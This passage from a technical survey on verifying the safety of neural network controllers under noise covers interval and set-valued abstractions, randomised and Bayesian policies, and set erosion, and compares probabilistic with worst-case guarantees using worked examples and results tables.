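The network and the aircraft model are the same in every row, so the drop from 1.0 to 0.0268 comes entirely from more precise analysis. A uniform grid at the finest resolution would have had 236 million cells.

The calculation for the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. It proved that the collision probability is below 0.0605 from every starting state with 40 seconds to go. The highest bound is for a cell where both aircraft are descending fast, one about 660 feet below the other. When both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. Simulations from a range of starting points showed the same pattern, with somewhat smaller regions of high risk.

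These figures apply to encounters in which the pilot often responds late or in the wrong direction, so they are not estimates of how often aircraft collide in service. The analysis also revealed an error in how the network policy had been generated, which Katz and colleagues say would have been easy to overlook.

The method works best for controllers with few inputs. The networks here have four, and Katz and colleagues do not expect the method to scale to controllers that take images as input.

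### Why independent intervals are loose

An interval model bounds each transition probability separately. The only constraint linking the probabilities is that they must add up to 1, so the model allows distributions that the real system could never produce.

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with six cells in a row and noise divided into five equally likely parts. From cell 1, the first part of the noise leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to cell 5 or 6. No part is certain to lead to one particular cell, so the lower bound on every transition probability from cell 1 is 0. The upper bound is 1/5 for the two end cells and 2/5 for the others.

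These intervals allow probabilities of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5 for cells 1 to 3 and 0 for cells 4 to 6. But the fourth and fifth parts of the noise always lead to cells 4 to 6, so those cells must have a combined probability of at least 2/5. If failure is certain from cells 1 to 3 and impossible from the others, the interval model allows a failure probability of 1, although the true probability cannot exceed 3/5.

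One remedy is to add bounds for groups of cells, such as "cell 5 or 6". Gracia and Lahijanian call the result a multi-interval model. It is tighter, but finding the worst distribution now requires a linear program for every cell and action, because sorting no longer works.

Their other remedy, a set-valued model, drops the intervals. It stores the probability of each part of the noise and the set of cells that this part can lead to. The worst case then picks the most dangerous cell in each set:

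F(k, i) = Σ_c P(c) · (the largest F(k+1, j) among the cells j that part c can reach from cell i).

In the example, this gives exactly 3/5. Katz and colleagues' calculation has the same form, but uses the nine combinations of accelerations instead of the parts of the noise. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same division of the states and the noise, a set-valued model is never looser than an interval or multi-interval model built from the same reachable sets.

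They compared the models on two wheeled robots and a building with heated rooms, none of which has a neural controller. The table gives the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success and the total time to build and solve the model.

| System | Model states | Parts of the noise | Gap, intervals | Gap, set-valued | Minutes, intervals | Minutes, set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
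| Robot, 2 variables | 901 | 145 | 0.156 | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Robot, 2 variables | 5,626 | 145 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 19.3 | 5.1 |
| Robot, 3 variables | 27,001 | 101 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 13.3 | 27.9 |
| Four rooms | 20,737 | 257 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1.9 | 7.4 |

The set-valued model was tighter in every test. It was also faster on the larger two-variable problem, but slower with three or four variables, where the sets of reachable cells overlap more. For the four rooms, it raised the average certified safety probability from 0.857 to 0.975. The multi-interval model reached only 0.894 on the same problem after two and a half hours, and it ran out of time after six hours on the three-variable robot with the noise split into 101 parts.

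Smaller cells do not always improve an interval model. On the two-variable robot, the average gap was 0.064 with both 2,026 and 3,601 states. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for refinement to succeed, which is that the distributions allowed from any one cell become increasingly similar as the cells shrink. Set-valued models meet this condition if the noise is bounded and the dynamics and transition probabilities are sufficiently regular, but interval models built from reachable sets may not.

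Suppose we make the cells and the parts of the noise in the six-cell example ten times smaller, so that each part still leads to one of two neighbouring cells. Every lower bound is still 0, and most upper bounds are still twice the probability of one part. The intervals therefore allow all the probability to fall in about half of the reachable cells, however small the cells become. This does not contradict Laurenti and Lahijanian's convergence proof, which uses the exact smallest and largest transition probabilities. Those are available for some systems, such as linear ones with Gaussian noise, but most methods for general nonlinear dynamics rely on reachable sets.

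### Reducing memory in higher dimensions

An interval model may need to store an interval for every pair of cells, so memory often runs out before computing time does. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, reduce the memory needed for systems whose noise is independent across axes. The probability of landing in a cell is then the product of the probabilities of landing in its range on each axis, so their model stores intervals only for the separate axes. On a grid of five by four cells, it stores 5 + 4 = 9 intervals per starting cell and action instead of 20.

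The reduction in the number of intervals grows with the dimension. With seven state variables and ten cells per axis, there are ten million cells. For each starting cell and action, a full interval model needs up to ten million intervals, while the axis-by-axis model needs 70. The bounds are also tighter, because the model allows only products of one distribution per axis. The method also covers noise distributions that are mixtures of such products. It finds a worst-case bound by solving a series of small linear programs, working through the axes one at a time.

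On test systems with six and seven state variables, this approach certified reach-avoid probabilities above 0.95 where existing tools returned only trivial bounds. But the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A rigid-body drone has twelve, so ten cells per axis would give 10¹² cells, and the recursion would have to update a value for each cell at every step.

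## Randomised policies and Bayesian neural network controllers

Most of the methods above compute probabilities over the disturbance v, for a controller that always takes the same action in the same state. A policy may also choose its actions at random, and the weights of a neural network may be uncertain because many different networks fit the training data about equally well.

Two papers can report the same kind of failure probability but average over different sources of randomness. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study a deterministic policy in a physical model without noise. The only randomness comes from faulty actuators, which sometimes fail to carry out a command or carry it out twice. Their later work removes the faults and uses a randomised policy instead.

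### Policies that draw their actions at random

A randomised policy maps each state to a distribution over actions. Reinforcement learning often produces such policies, because trying different actions in the same state helps the learner explore. If the policy adds independent Gaussian noise to a continuous action, we can treat that noise as part of v. In the running example, action noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would raise the total standard deviation from 0.1 to about 0.112. If the policy chooses from a finite list of actions, the probability of each action changes with the state, and we have to bound that probability over whole regions of states to prove safety.

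Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this for networks that give each action a score and convert the scores z₁, …, z_m into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(action j) = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_m)).

For each region, the method first finds the highest and lowest score of every action by encoding the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 0 if the unit is active and 1 if it is not. The softmax is not linear, so the method applies it afterwards. The probability of an action rises with its own score and falls with the others, so its upper bound combines its own highest score with the lowest scores of the other actions. Its lower bound combines its own lowest score with the highest scores of the others.

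Suppose one action's score lies between 1 and 2 in some region, and the other's between 0 and 1. The probability of the first action is then between 0.5 and 0.881. If the first score is always exactly one higher than the second, the true probability is 0.731 throughout the region. The bounds are wider than necessary because they treat the scores as independent.

Bacci and Parker also enclose the states that each action can lead to. The result is an interval model like those in the previous section, except that the intervals come from the policy instead of the noise. They build it forwards from the initial states and solve it by interval value iteration, which gives an upper bound on the failure probability.

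If the bounds on some action's probability are too far apart, the method splits the region. To save time, it first evaluates the policy at 1,000 random states in the region. If an action's probability varies across these states by more than the permitted spread, the method splits the region without solving the integer programs. It chooses the cut that best separates states where an action is likely from states where it is unlikely.

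The three test tasks were to keep a ball bouncing, to follow another car without hitting it, and to balance a pendulum. The policies had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The table shows selected results. "Merging" is a shortcut that replaces a new region with an earlier one that contains it.

| Task | Steps | Shape of regions | Permitted spread | Merging | Failure bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
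| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | boxes | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | boxes | 0.1 | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 |
| Car following | 7 | boxes | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car following | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | boxes | 0.5 | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

For the ball, changing only the shape lowers the bound from 0.63 to 0, so the 0.63 came entirely from the analysis. The horizons are typically the longest the method could handle within three hours.

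The horizon is very short for the car. The car in front drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and the controlled car may start 3 metres behind it at 32. The controlled car can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so it would close 8 metres before matching the other car's speed. From that start it crashes within about 0.84 seconds, even if it brakes the whole time. The seven steps must end before then, because otherwise no failure bound below 1 could hold for every start. A bound of 0.031 can therefore hold even if a crash is certain soon after the horizon.

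### Why the most likely action is not a substitute

A policy that always takes its most likely action is a different controller from the original randomised policy, although it is simpler to analyse because it has a single action in each state.

In the running example, suppose that at every step the policy chooses u = −0.5x with probability 0.99 and u = +0.5x with probability 0.01. The wrong choice pushes the state away from the centre, and the closed loop for that step becomes x' = 1.5x + v. If we keep only the most likely action, we get the earlier controller, which fails within ten steps with probability below 10⁻¹⁵. The randomised policy fails with probability about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ from the worst starting state. Without noise, it would take four wrong choices in a row to push the state from 0.25 past the edge at 1, but two or three are usually enough when there is noise.

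Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compare a stochastic policy with a version that always takes the most likely action, using small games with finitely many states. They compute the trained network's action probabilities in every state the policy can reach and pass the resulting Markov chain to a model checker. In an abstraction of Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall while objects fall, the probability of eventually being hit was 0 for the version that takes the most likely action and 1 for the stochastic policy. In the other two games, both versions gave the same probabilities to the two decimals reported.

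The contrast is so extreme for Crazy Climber because the result has no time limit. A softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so in a game that goes on forever, even a very rare mistake happens eventually, though the probability of 1 does not show how soon. Checking the real policy also involved more states (40,960 instead of 8,192) and took longer (about 22 minutes instead of two and a half).

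Many engineers train a randomised policy and then deploy a deterministic version that always takes the most likely action. The deterministic version is the right one to verify, and a bound for the randomised policy doesn't apply to it. For example, a robot blocked by a wall may get free only because its randomised policy sometimes sidesteps. If its most likely action is to push forward, the deployed version will keep pushing and never get free.

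### Weights drawn once or redrawn at every step

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Training starts from a prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, which assigns more probability to weights that fit the data well. Drawing one set of weights from the posterior gives an ordinary neural network.

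A statement such as "the controller is safe with probability 0.99 under the posterior" is incomplete unless it specifies when the weights are drawn. In the running example, suppose the posterior puts probability 0.99 on a gain of −0.5 and 0.01 on a gain of +0.5, where the action is the gain times the state.

If the controller redraws its weights at every step, it is the randomised policy above, and it fails within ten steps with probability of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. If it draws them once at the start, a bad draw lasts for the whole run. From a start at 0.25, the bad gain carries the state out of the safe set in more than 99% of runs, so the overall failure probability is about 1%. This is roughly 3,000 times higher than when the weights are redrawn at every step, although the posterior, physics and noise are the same.

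Let V_w(0, x₀) be the failure probability with fixed weights w. If the weights are drawn once, the overall failure probability is the average of V_w(0, x₀) over the posterior, which averages the outcomes of whole runs. If they are redrawn at each step, we average the transition probabilities first and then run the backward recursion. The state is a Markov process only when the weights are redrawn. When they are drawn once, earlier states carry information about which weights are in use, which helps predict the next state.

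Over long runs, redrawing the weights can be more dangerous than drawing them once. With a single draw, the failure probability stays at about 1% for any practical horizon, because nearly all the failures come early. With redrawn weights, each additional step adds about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the failure probability, so the redrawn controller becomes the more dangerous one after roughly 50,000 steps, or about eight minutes at 100 steps a second.

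The program that runs a controller determines whether its weights are drawn once or redrawn at every time step. If the weights instead describe an engineer's uncertainty about a machine's physics, a single draw is usually the better match, because an unknown mass or friction does not change at every time step.

Policies with memory raise a similar difficulty. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from step to step, so the physical state alone no longer determines what happens next. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, run the policy to sample the hidden states it produces, then estimate how likely undesired behaviour is, with a statistical bound on the error. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) distinguishes techniques with sound guarantees from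 probabilistic ones, and an estimate from samples is probabilistic. Marzari and Marchesini's bound may itself be wrong with some small probability, whereas Bacci and Parker's bound on a probability is proven.

### Restricting the posterior to safe weights

A Gaussian posterior gives some probability to every region of weights, including those that make the controller useless. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) conclude that controllers with such posteriors are usually unsafe by default. They look for a set of weights that keeps the system safe forever and restrict the controller to it, rather than bounding the probability of failure.

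The set is a box that allows each weight to differ from its posterior mean by at most ε. To prove that the box is safe, they search for an invariant, a set of states that

- contains every initial state;
- contains no unsafe state;
- is impossible to leave in one step, for any weights in the box.

A second neural network, without random weights, represents the invariant. A learner-verifier loop like the one for reach-avoid certificates trains this network, using mixed-integer programming as the verifier. When verification succeeds, the procedure increases ε and tries again. The final controller draws weights from the posterior as before and rejects any draw outside the box.

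We can illustrate this with the running example if we remove the noise, as Lechner and colleagues do in their physical models. Let the gain be the only random weight, with a Gaussian posterior of mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.25. A gain between −1 and 0, which is within two standard deviations of the mean, never moves the state further from the centre, so a run that uses only such gains always stays between −0.25 and 0.25. If the controller instead draws one gain from the full posterior and keeps it, the gain is positive with probability about 2.3%. The state then grows until it leaves the safe set, unless it started at exactly 0.

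The guarantee covers every sequence of weights from the box, so it holds whether the controller samples its weights once or at every step. It is not probabilistic and does not depend on the shape of the posterior inside the box.

Lechner and colleagues tested the method on an unstable linear system, a pendulum and a collision-avoidance task, each with two or three state variables. When the weights were random from the second layer onwards, the largest box they verified reached two standard deviations on all three tasks. With random weights in every layer, it reached 0.5 standard deviations on the linear system and 1.5 on the other two. These searches took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes. Without retraining on counterexamples, five of the six searches failed.

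A box of two standard deviations contains very little of the posterior of a large network. It includes 95.4% of the distribution of one Gaussian weight, but about 1% of the posterior for 100 independent weights and less than 10⁻²⁰ for 1,000. Drawing each weight separately from its permitted range avoids discarding draws that fall outside the box, but the restricted controller's distribution still differs greatly from the one that training produced. The proof therefore gives almost no information about how safe the original controller was. The method also does not cover random disturbances in the physics, which Lechner and colleagues leave to future work.

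### When a Bayesian network models the dynamics

Bayesian networks can also stand in for unknown physics. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, learn a model of the form

x' = f_w(x, u) + v,

where f_w is a neural network with random weights w and v is Gaussian noise. The controller is an ordinary neural network. They want a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, which here averages over both the noise and the posterior for w.

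They divide the state space into cells and work backwards from the target, as in the interval models. For a given cell and time step, they choose a threshold c and draw weights from the posterior. They put a small box around each draw and use bound propagation to enclose all the next states that the cell, the controller and this box of weights can produce, for noise within a range that contains 99% of its distribution on each axis. If every one of these states lies in a cell whose bound at the next step is at least c, they accept the box. With n state variables, the new bound for the cell is

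c × 0.99ⁿ × (posterior probability of the accepted boxes).

The bound is valid because weights and noise of this kind occur with at least the probability given by the last two factors, and the system then succeeds with probability at least c. But the factor 0.99ⁿ applies at every step, so with four state variables, the bound for a state that needs ten steps to reach the target is at most 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67, however good the controller is.

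The table compares the certified bounds with simulations from the same starting states, all close to the target. In the last two columns, Wicker and colleagues chose the actions to maximise the certified bound.

| Vehicle | Simulated, original policy | Certified, original policy | Simulated, new actions | Certified, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
| Car | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
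| Hovercraft | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

The simulations use the learned model, so they test how tight the bounds are, not whether the model is accurate. The paper also gives a bound for a robot car with 25 dimensions, but it covers only a single step, in which the car must not move away from its goal.

*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) extends the method and tests it on a point mass that steers around obstacles. The system has four state variables, and the horizon is 50 steps. Choosing actions to maximise the bound raised its average over the state space from about 0.2 to between 0.6 and 0.79, depending on the obstacle layout. Certifying one policy took six hours on 90 logical processor cores.

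They state that their model redraws the weights at every step. This makes the backward recursion possible, but it treats the unknown physics as if it changed a little at each step. In the running example, such a model would give a failure probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ over ten steps, whereas a single unknown gain gives 1%.

*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) keeps the unknown parameters fixed along each path. The method searches for a barrier condition that holds for every model in a credible set, which contains the true model with posterior probability at least 1 − η. If it finds one, the system stays safe with posterior probability at least 1 − η. This guarantee can hold for all time because each model is a differential equation without noise. In the noise-free running example, the credible set would contain only the gain of −0.5,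 and the guarantee would be 0.99.

### What a bound under a posterior means

Suppose that a machine's unknown gain is either −0.5 or +0.5, that +0.5 is the bad value, and that the data are 99 times more likely under −0.5. If the engineer's prior gives the two values equal probability, the posterior probability of the bad gain is 1%. If the prior gives the bad gain a probability of 10%, the posterior is about 0.1%, and if it gives 90%, the posterior is about 8%. The machine and the data are the same in all three cases, but the certified failure probability would vary by a factor of more than 70.

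This machine practically never fails within ten steps if its gain is −0.5 and nearly always does if its gain is +0.5, so none of these figures is its failure frequency. The 1% would be the failure frequency across a fleet of machines whose gains varied in the proportions the prior assumed.

A further problem is that the certified bound can depend on how the posterior is approximated. Exact posteriors are intractable for neural networks, so researchers use methods such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws many samples of the weights, or variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution such as a Gaussian. On one obstacle layout, Wicker and colleagues' average certified bound for a learned policy was 0.399 with variational inference and 0.212 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Variational inference is known to underestimate uncertainty, and the model with the lower estimated uncertainty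 received the better certificate. Some of the gap may come from the policies, because each was learned together with its model. When Wicker and colleagues chose the actions to maximise the bound, the two averages were close, at 0.762 and 0.789.

This objection has much less force when the random weights belong to the controller. If the controller draws its weights with a random number generator, the engineer knows their distribution exactly, whether or not it is a sensible posterior, and probabilities over the draws are real frequencies. The difficulty arises when the distribution describes someone's beliefs about the physics.

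For that case, Wicker and colleagues reply in their 2021 paper that it makes sense to verify a system relative to one's beliefs about its unknown dynamics. They concede that the certified probability may not match the true one if those beliefs are flawed, and note that better inference methods now scale to large problems. Better inference removes the error from approximating the posterior but doesn't correct a bad prior.

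A stronger reply comes from PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the average performance of controllers drawn from a distribution by their measured performance on data. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) applies it to neural controllers, and the paper ensures stability separately, through the architecture of the network. For failure rates, a standard bound of this type is

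true average ≤ measured average + √( (D + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ),

where N is the number of independent test runs, 1 − δ is the confidence, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chosen distribution over weights is from the prior. The bound is valid for any prior fixed before seeing the data. A bad prior increases D and so weakens the bound, but does not make it false.

In the two-gain example, the controller's distribution is fixed at 99% on the good gain and 1% on the bad one. With 1,000 runs and 99% confidence, the added term is 0.066 if the prior probability of the bad gain is 10%, 0.069 if it is 50% and 0.074 if it is 90%. The prior therefore has little effect, but the added term is far larger than the 1% failure rate. Reducing the added term to 0.001 would take about seven million runs.

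A controller can also use a posterior without relying on it for the whole guarantee. *BC-MPPI* (2025) describes a planner that compares many candidate action sequences and gives less weight to those that a Bayesian neural network predicts are likely to violate a constraint. The paper suggests a runtime monitor that switches to a simpler, formally verified mode when this safety weight falls too low. A poor posterior could still trigger the switch too late, so the fallback has to be safe from whatever state the system is in when it takes over.

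## Probabilistic and worst-case guarantees compared

A worst-case safety guarantee covers every sequence of disturbances from a fixed set W, however unlikely, so proving it does not require probabilities. Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis of aircraft collision-avoidance networks takes this approach, while Katz and colleagues' later analysis of similar networks gives a probability.

### Two different claims

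The worst-case claim for a set W and a horizon H is that

x(k) ∉ A for every k = 0, …, H, for every x(0) in I and all v(0), …, v(H−1) in W.

A probabilistic guarantee means that Safety(x₀) ≥ 1 − δ for every x₀ in I, where the noise has distribution P and δ is the acceptable failure probability.

Neither claim implies the other, because the worst-case claim does not involve P and the probabilistic claim does not involve W. In the running example with the controller on, the system is safe for all disturbances between −0.5 and 0.5. If the real noise is +2 or −2 with equal probability, the system leaves the safe set at the first step.

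A probabilistic guarantee can also hold where a worst-case one fails. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the same loop fails within ten steps with probability below 10⁻¹⁵. But it is not safe for all disturbances up to 0.6, because a constant disturbance of 0.6 moves the state from 0.25 to 0.725, 0.9625 and then 1.08. The Gaussian noise reaches 0.6 three times in a row with probability of only about 10⁻²⁷, so this path has almost no effect on the safety probability.

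We can turn a worst-case proof into a probabilistic guarantee if we know how likely the disturbances are to stay in W. If all H disturbances lie in W with probability at least 1 − δ, then the run is safe with at least that probability, because the worst-case proof covers every run whose disturbances stay in W.

Gleason, Vinod and Oishi (2018), in *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube*, prove this for independent noise. Each disturbance must then lie in W with probability (1 − δ)^(1/H). For δ = 0.01 and H = 10, this is about 0.999, so for Gaussian noise W must extend to 3.29 standard deviations. They use the result to find the states from which some controller can keep the system safe. Working back from the last step, they shrink the set of acceptable states to leave room for every disturbance in W, then find the states from which some action leads into the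 shrunken set. This method needs no grid over states or disturbances, but the resulting set is usually smaller than the true one.

They also obtain a lower bound on the failure probability. If every disturbance sequence in a set leads to failure, the failure probability is at least the probability of that set. In the running example with the controller off, six consecutive disturbances above 0.125 move the state from 0.25 past the edge, so the failure probability is at least 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The true value is 0.0116, so this bound can be very loose too.

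### Truncating the noise

With the controller on and W = [−0.5, 0.5], the system stays safe forever, as in the earlier example of noise cut off at ±0.5. The proof assumes only that each disturbance lies in W, so it also covers a constant disturbance and an opponent who watches the state and chooses each disturbance to do the most harm.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 exceeds 0.5 in size with probability 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per step. The probability that this happens at least once in ten steps is at most 5.7 × 10⁻⁶, which also bounds the failure probability. The exponential barrier gives a bound of 1.2 × 10⁻¹², almost five million times lower. The truncation bound is much weaker because it counts a run as failed as soon as one disturbance exceeds 0.5, although such a disturbance carries the state only about halfway from the centre to the edge.

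However, the truncation bound is valid for more kinds of noise. It adds up ten probabilities, which does not require the disturbances to be independent, and it does not depend on the shape of the distribution inside W. Suppose one Gaussian draw v persists for the whole run, like a steady wind. Each disturbance still has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the state now settles near 2v, and the failure probability is about 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. This is within the truncation bound but more than 400,000 times the barrier's figure, because the barrier proof assumes an independent draw at every step.

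Truncation works badly with the controller off, because each disturbance adds to the previous ones. A system that starts at 0.25 is certain to stay safe for ten steps only if no disturbance exceeds 0.075, or three quarters of a standard deviation. Ten independent draws all stay that small with probability 0.0024, so truncation certifies only that probability of safety, while the true value is 0.9884.

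### Why worst-case errors build up

Worst-case analysis allows every disturbance to push in the same direction. If each can be as large as b, t of them can add up to bt. Independent random disturbances partly cancel, and the sum of t of them has a standard deviation of σ√t, where σ is the standard deviation of each. Over 100 steps, the worst-case total grows by a factor of 100 and the typical random total by a factor of 10.

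A controller that pulls the state back reduces the difference, because the effects of old disturbances fade. If each step shrinks distances by a factor L below 1, the worst-case total approaches b/(1 − L) and the standard deviation approaches σ/√(1 − L²). Relative to a single disturbance, the worst-case total grows √((1 + L)/(1 − L)) times as much as the standard deviation. This ratio is about 1.7 for L = 0.5 and about 14 for L = 0.99, so worst-case analysis is most conservative when the controller corrects errors slowly.

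### Set erosion

Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, use a worst-case verifier without assuming that all the noise pushes in the same direction. Their method, set erosion, compares each random run X with a noise-free run x from the same starting state. It has three steps:

- find radii r(k) such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, X(k) stays within r(k) of x(k) at every step;
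- shrink the safe set at step k by removing every state within r(k) of the unsafe set;
- prove that the noise-free run stays in the shrunken set, using any deterministic verifier.

The random run is then safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Like truncation, the method excludes an unlikely event, but this event is a large total deviation rather than a single large disturbance.

The radius depends on a Lipschitz constant L for one noise-free step of the closed loop. The noise must be independent from step to step and sub-Gaussian, which means that it has mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with some variance σ². In one dimension, the radius is

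r(k) = √( 2 · s(k) · ln(2H/δ) ), with s(k) = σ²(1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾).

For a linear system with Gaussian noise, s(k) is the variance of the deviation. The factor H inside the logarithm comes from allowing a failure probability of δ/H at each step. In n dimensions there is an extra term, and the radius grows roughly with √n.

With the controller off, L = 1, so for H = 10 and δ = 0.01 the radius at step 10 is √(0.2 × ln 2000) ≈ 1.23. Under the same assumptions, the truncation method must use a disturbance bound of 0.39 per step, which adds up to 3.90 over ten steps. Both figures exceed 0.75, the distance from the worst starting point to the edge, so neither proves safety. No sound method could certify a safety probability of 0.99, because the true probability is 0.9884.

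With the controller on, L = 0.5. The tightest point is step 2, when the noise-free run is at most 0.0625 and the edge is 0.9375 away. Setting r(2) to this distance and solving for δ gives a failure probability of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴. This is about a hundred times lower than the exponential barrier's bound and about twenty times higher than the bound from the exact Gaussian formula.

### Where the radius comes from

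A simpler way to find a radius is to bound the average squared deviation at step k by s(k) and apply Markov's inequality, which gives a radius of √(s(k)/δ). With the controller off and δ = 10⁻⁶, this radius is 316 at step 10, which is useless for a safe set of width 2.

*Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) replaces the square with an exponential function. For a deviation z, it averages exp(λ⟨ℓ, z⟩) over all unit vectors ℓ, where ⟨ℓ, z⟩ is the component of z along ℓ. In one dimension this average is cosh(λz), the function used for the time-varying barrier above.

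The function depends only on the size of z and grows with it. If L = 1, the noise-free part of a step cannot increase the function's value, and the noise multiplies its expected value by at most exp(λ²σ²/2). After k steps, the expected value is at most exp(λ²σ²k/2). Applying Markov's inequality and choosing the best λ gives a radius that grows only with √ln(1/δ). In the example, this reduces the radius at step 10 from 316 to 1.7. For other values of L, the proof first rescales the deviation by Lᵏ. The paper also shows that, without further assumptions, no bound can depend on δ or n in a fundamentally better way.

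This radius applies to a single step, and covering a whole path requires the extra factor H in the logarithm. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) removes that factor by applying the maximal inequality for supermartingales to the whole path. With the controller off and δ = 0.01, the radius falls from 1.23 to 1.03. A radius of 0.75 certifies a safety probability of 0.88, compared with 0.8375 from the barrier x². The time-varying barrier certifies about 0.94. Set erosion gives a lower figure partly because it leaves the same margin on both sides of the noise-free run, although only one edge is close.

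The whole-path bound is loose for a loop that contracts strongly. With the controller on and δ = 0.01, its radius at the first step is 96, compared with 0.39 for the step-by-step bound. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the horizon into short intervals, apply the whole-path bound within each, and add up the failure probabilities. The whole-path bound also works in continuous time, where it is impossible to add up a failure probability for each of infinitely many moments.

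### Experiments

The simplest test in the 2024 safety paper uses the system x' = 0.99x + v, with noise of variance 0.001 and horizons of 100 and 200 steps. Liu and colleagues compared their bound with three million simulated runs and with an earlier martingale bound. For larger safe sets, their bound was close to the simulated failure rate and far below the martingale bound. Their formula gives a failure probability of at most 0.002 over 100 steps for a safe set from −1 to 1. Their formula for truncated noise gives no guarantee until the safe set extends to about 6.5 on each side.

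They also verified a wheeled vehicle that has to avoid three obstacles. Its three state variables describe its position and heading, and its controller was designed by hand. For δ = 10⁻⁴, the software tool FOSSIL found a barrier certificate for the noise-free vehicle on the shrunken safe set. None of 20,000 simulated random runs hit an obstacle. The proof uses Lipschitz constants that they estimated by simulation, so it holds only if these estimates are true upper bounds.

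*Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* includes an example in which a fixed-wing drone with four state variables follows a straight line for 200 steps. All 2,000 simulated runs stayed inside the envelope computed for δ = 10⁻⁴. Because δ bounds the probability of leaving the envelope at each step separately, the proven bound for leaving it at some point in the flight is 200 times higher, or 2%.

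Liu and colleagues also used set erosion to design a controller for three masses connected by springs and dampers, a system with six state variables. They used model predictive control, which plans ahead at every step by solving an optimisation problem. With a radius based on Markov's inequality, the planner had no solution for any δ below 0.04. With the new radius, it worked for δ = 0.002, and all 3,000 simulated runs met the constraints. *Trajectory Optimization of Stochastic Systems under Chance Constraints via Set Erosion* (2025) and *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) develop this approach, in which the planner treats a probabilistic constraint as an ordinary constraint on the noise-free path.

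### Applying set erosion to neural controllers

None of the controllers in these experiments is a neural network. In principle the method extends to neural networks, because it accepts any deterministic verifier and several exist for systems with neural network controllers. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use linear programming and split the set of starting states into parts. They report bounds ten times less conservative than those of the previous best method, in half the computing time. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) encloses the reachable states in boxes and allows any disturbance from a given box. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) encloses the reachable states by bound propagation.

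The main difficulty is bounding the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop tightly. In the running example with H = 10 and δ = 0.01, using the loose value of 1.5 from the RASM grid calculation instead of the true 0.5 raises the radius at step 10 from 0.45 to about 20, which leaves the shrunken safe set empty. Set erosion therefore needs a bound that accounts for how the controller's action opposes the state.

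The deterministic verifier can lose accuracy too. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) studies a neural network that drives an underpowered car up a hill. The proof that the car always reaches the top holds for disturbances up to 0.25. In simulations where the disturbance always opposed the car's acceleration, the car reached the top at every disturbance level below 0.5. If opposing the acceleration is the most harmful disturbance, the proof covers only half of the range the car can tolerate.

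### When each guarantee is more useful

A worst-case guarantee is better when someone may choose the disturbance. An attacker who feeds false readings to a sensor does not draw them from a fixed distribution, and may choose a sequence to which a probabilistic proof assigns negligible probability.

A worst-case guarantee is also the better choice when faults persist. The total disturbance grows with √t only if individual disturbances tend to cancel, but a jammed control surface or a miscalibrated sensor pushes the same way at every step. The total then grows in proportion to t, so the worst-case calculation is realistic. A worst-case guarantee can also be used when an engineer knows the largest force a motor can produce but not how often each smaller force occurs.

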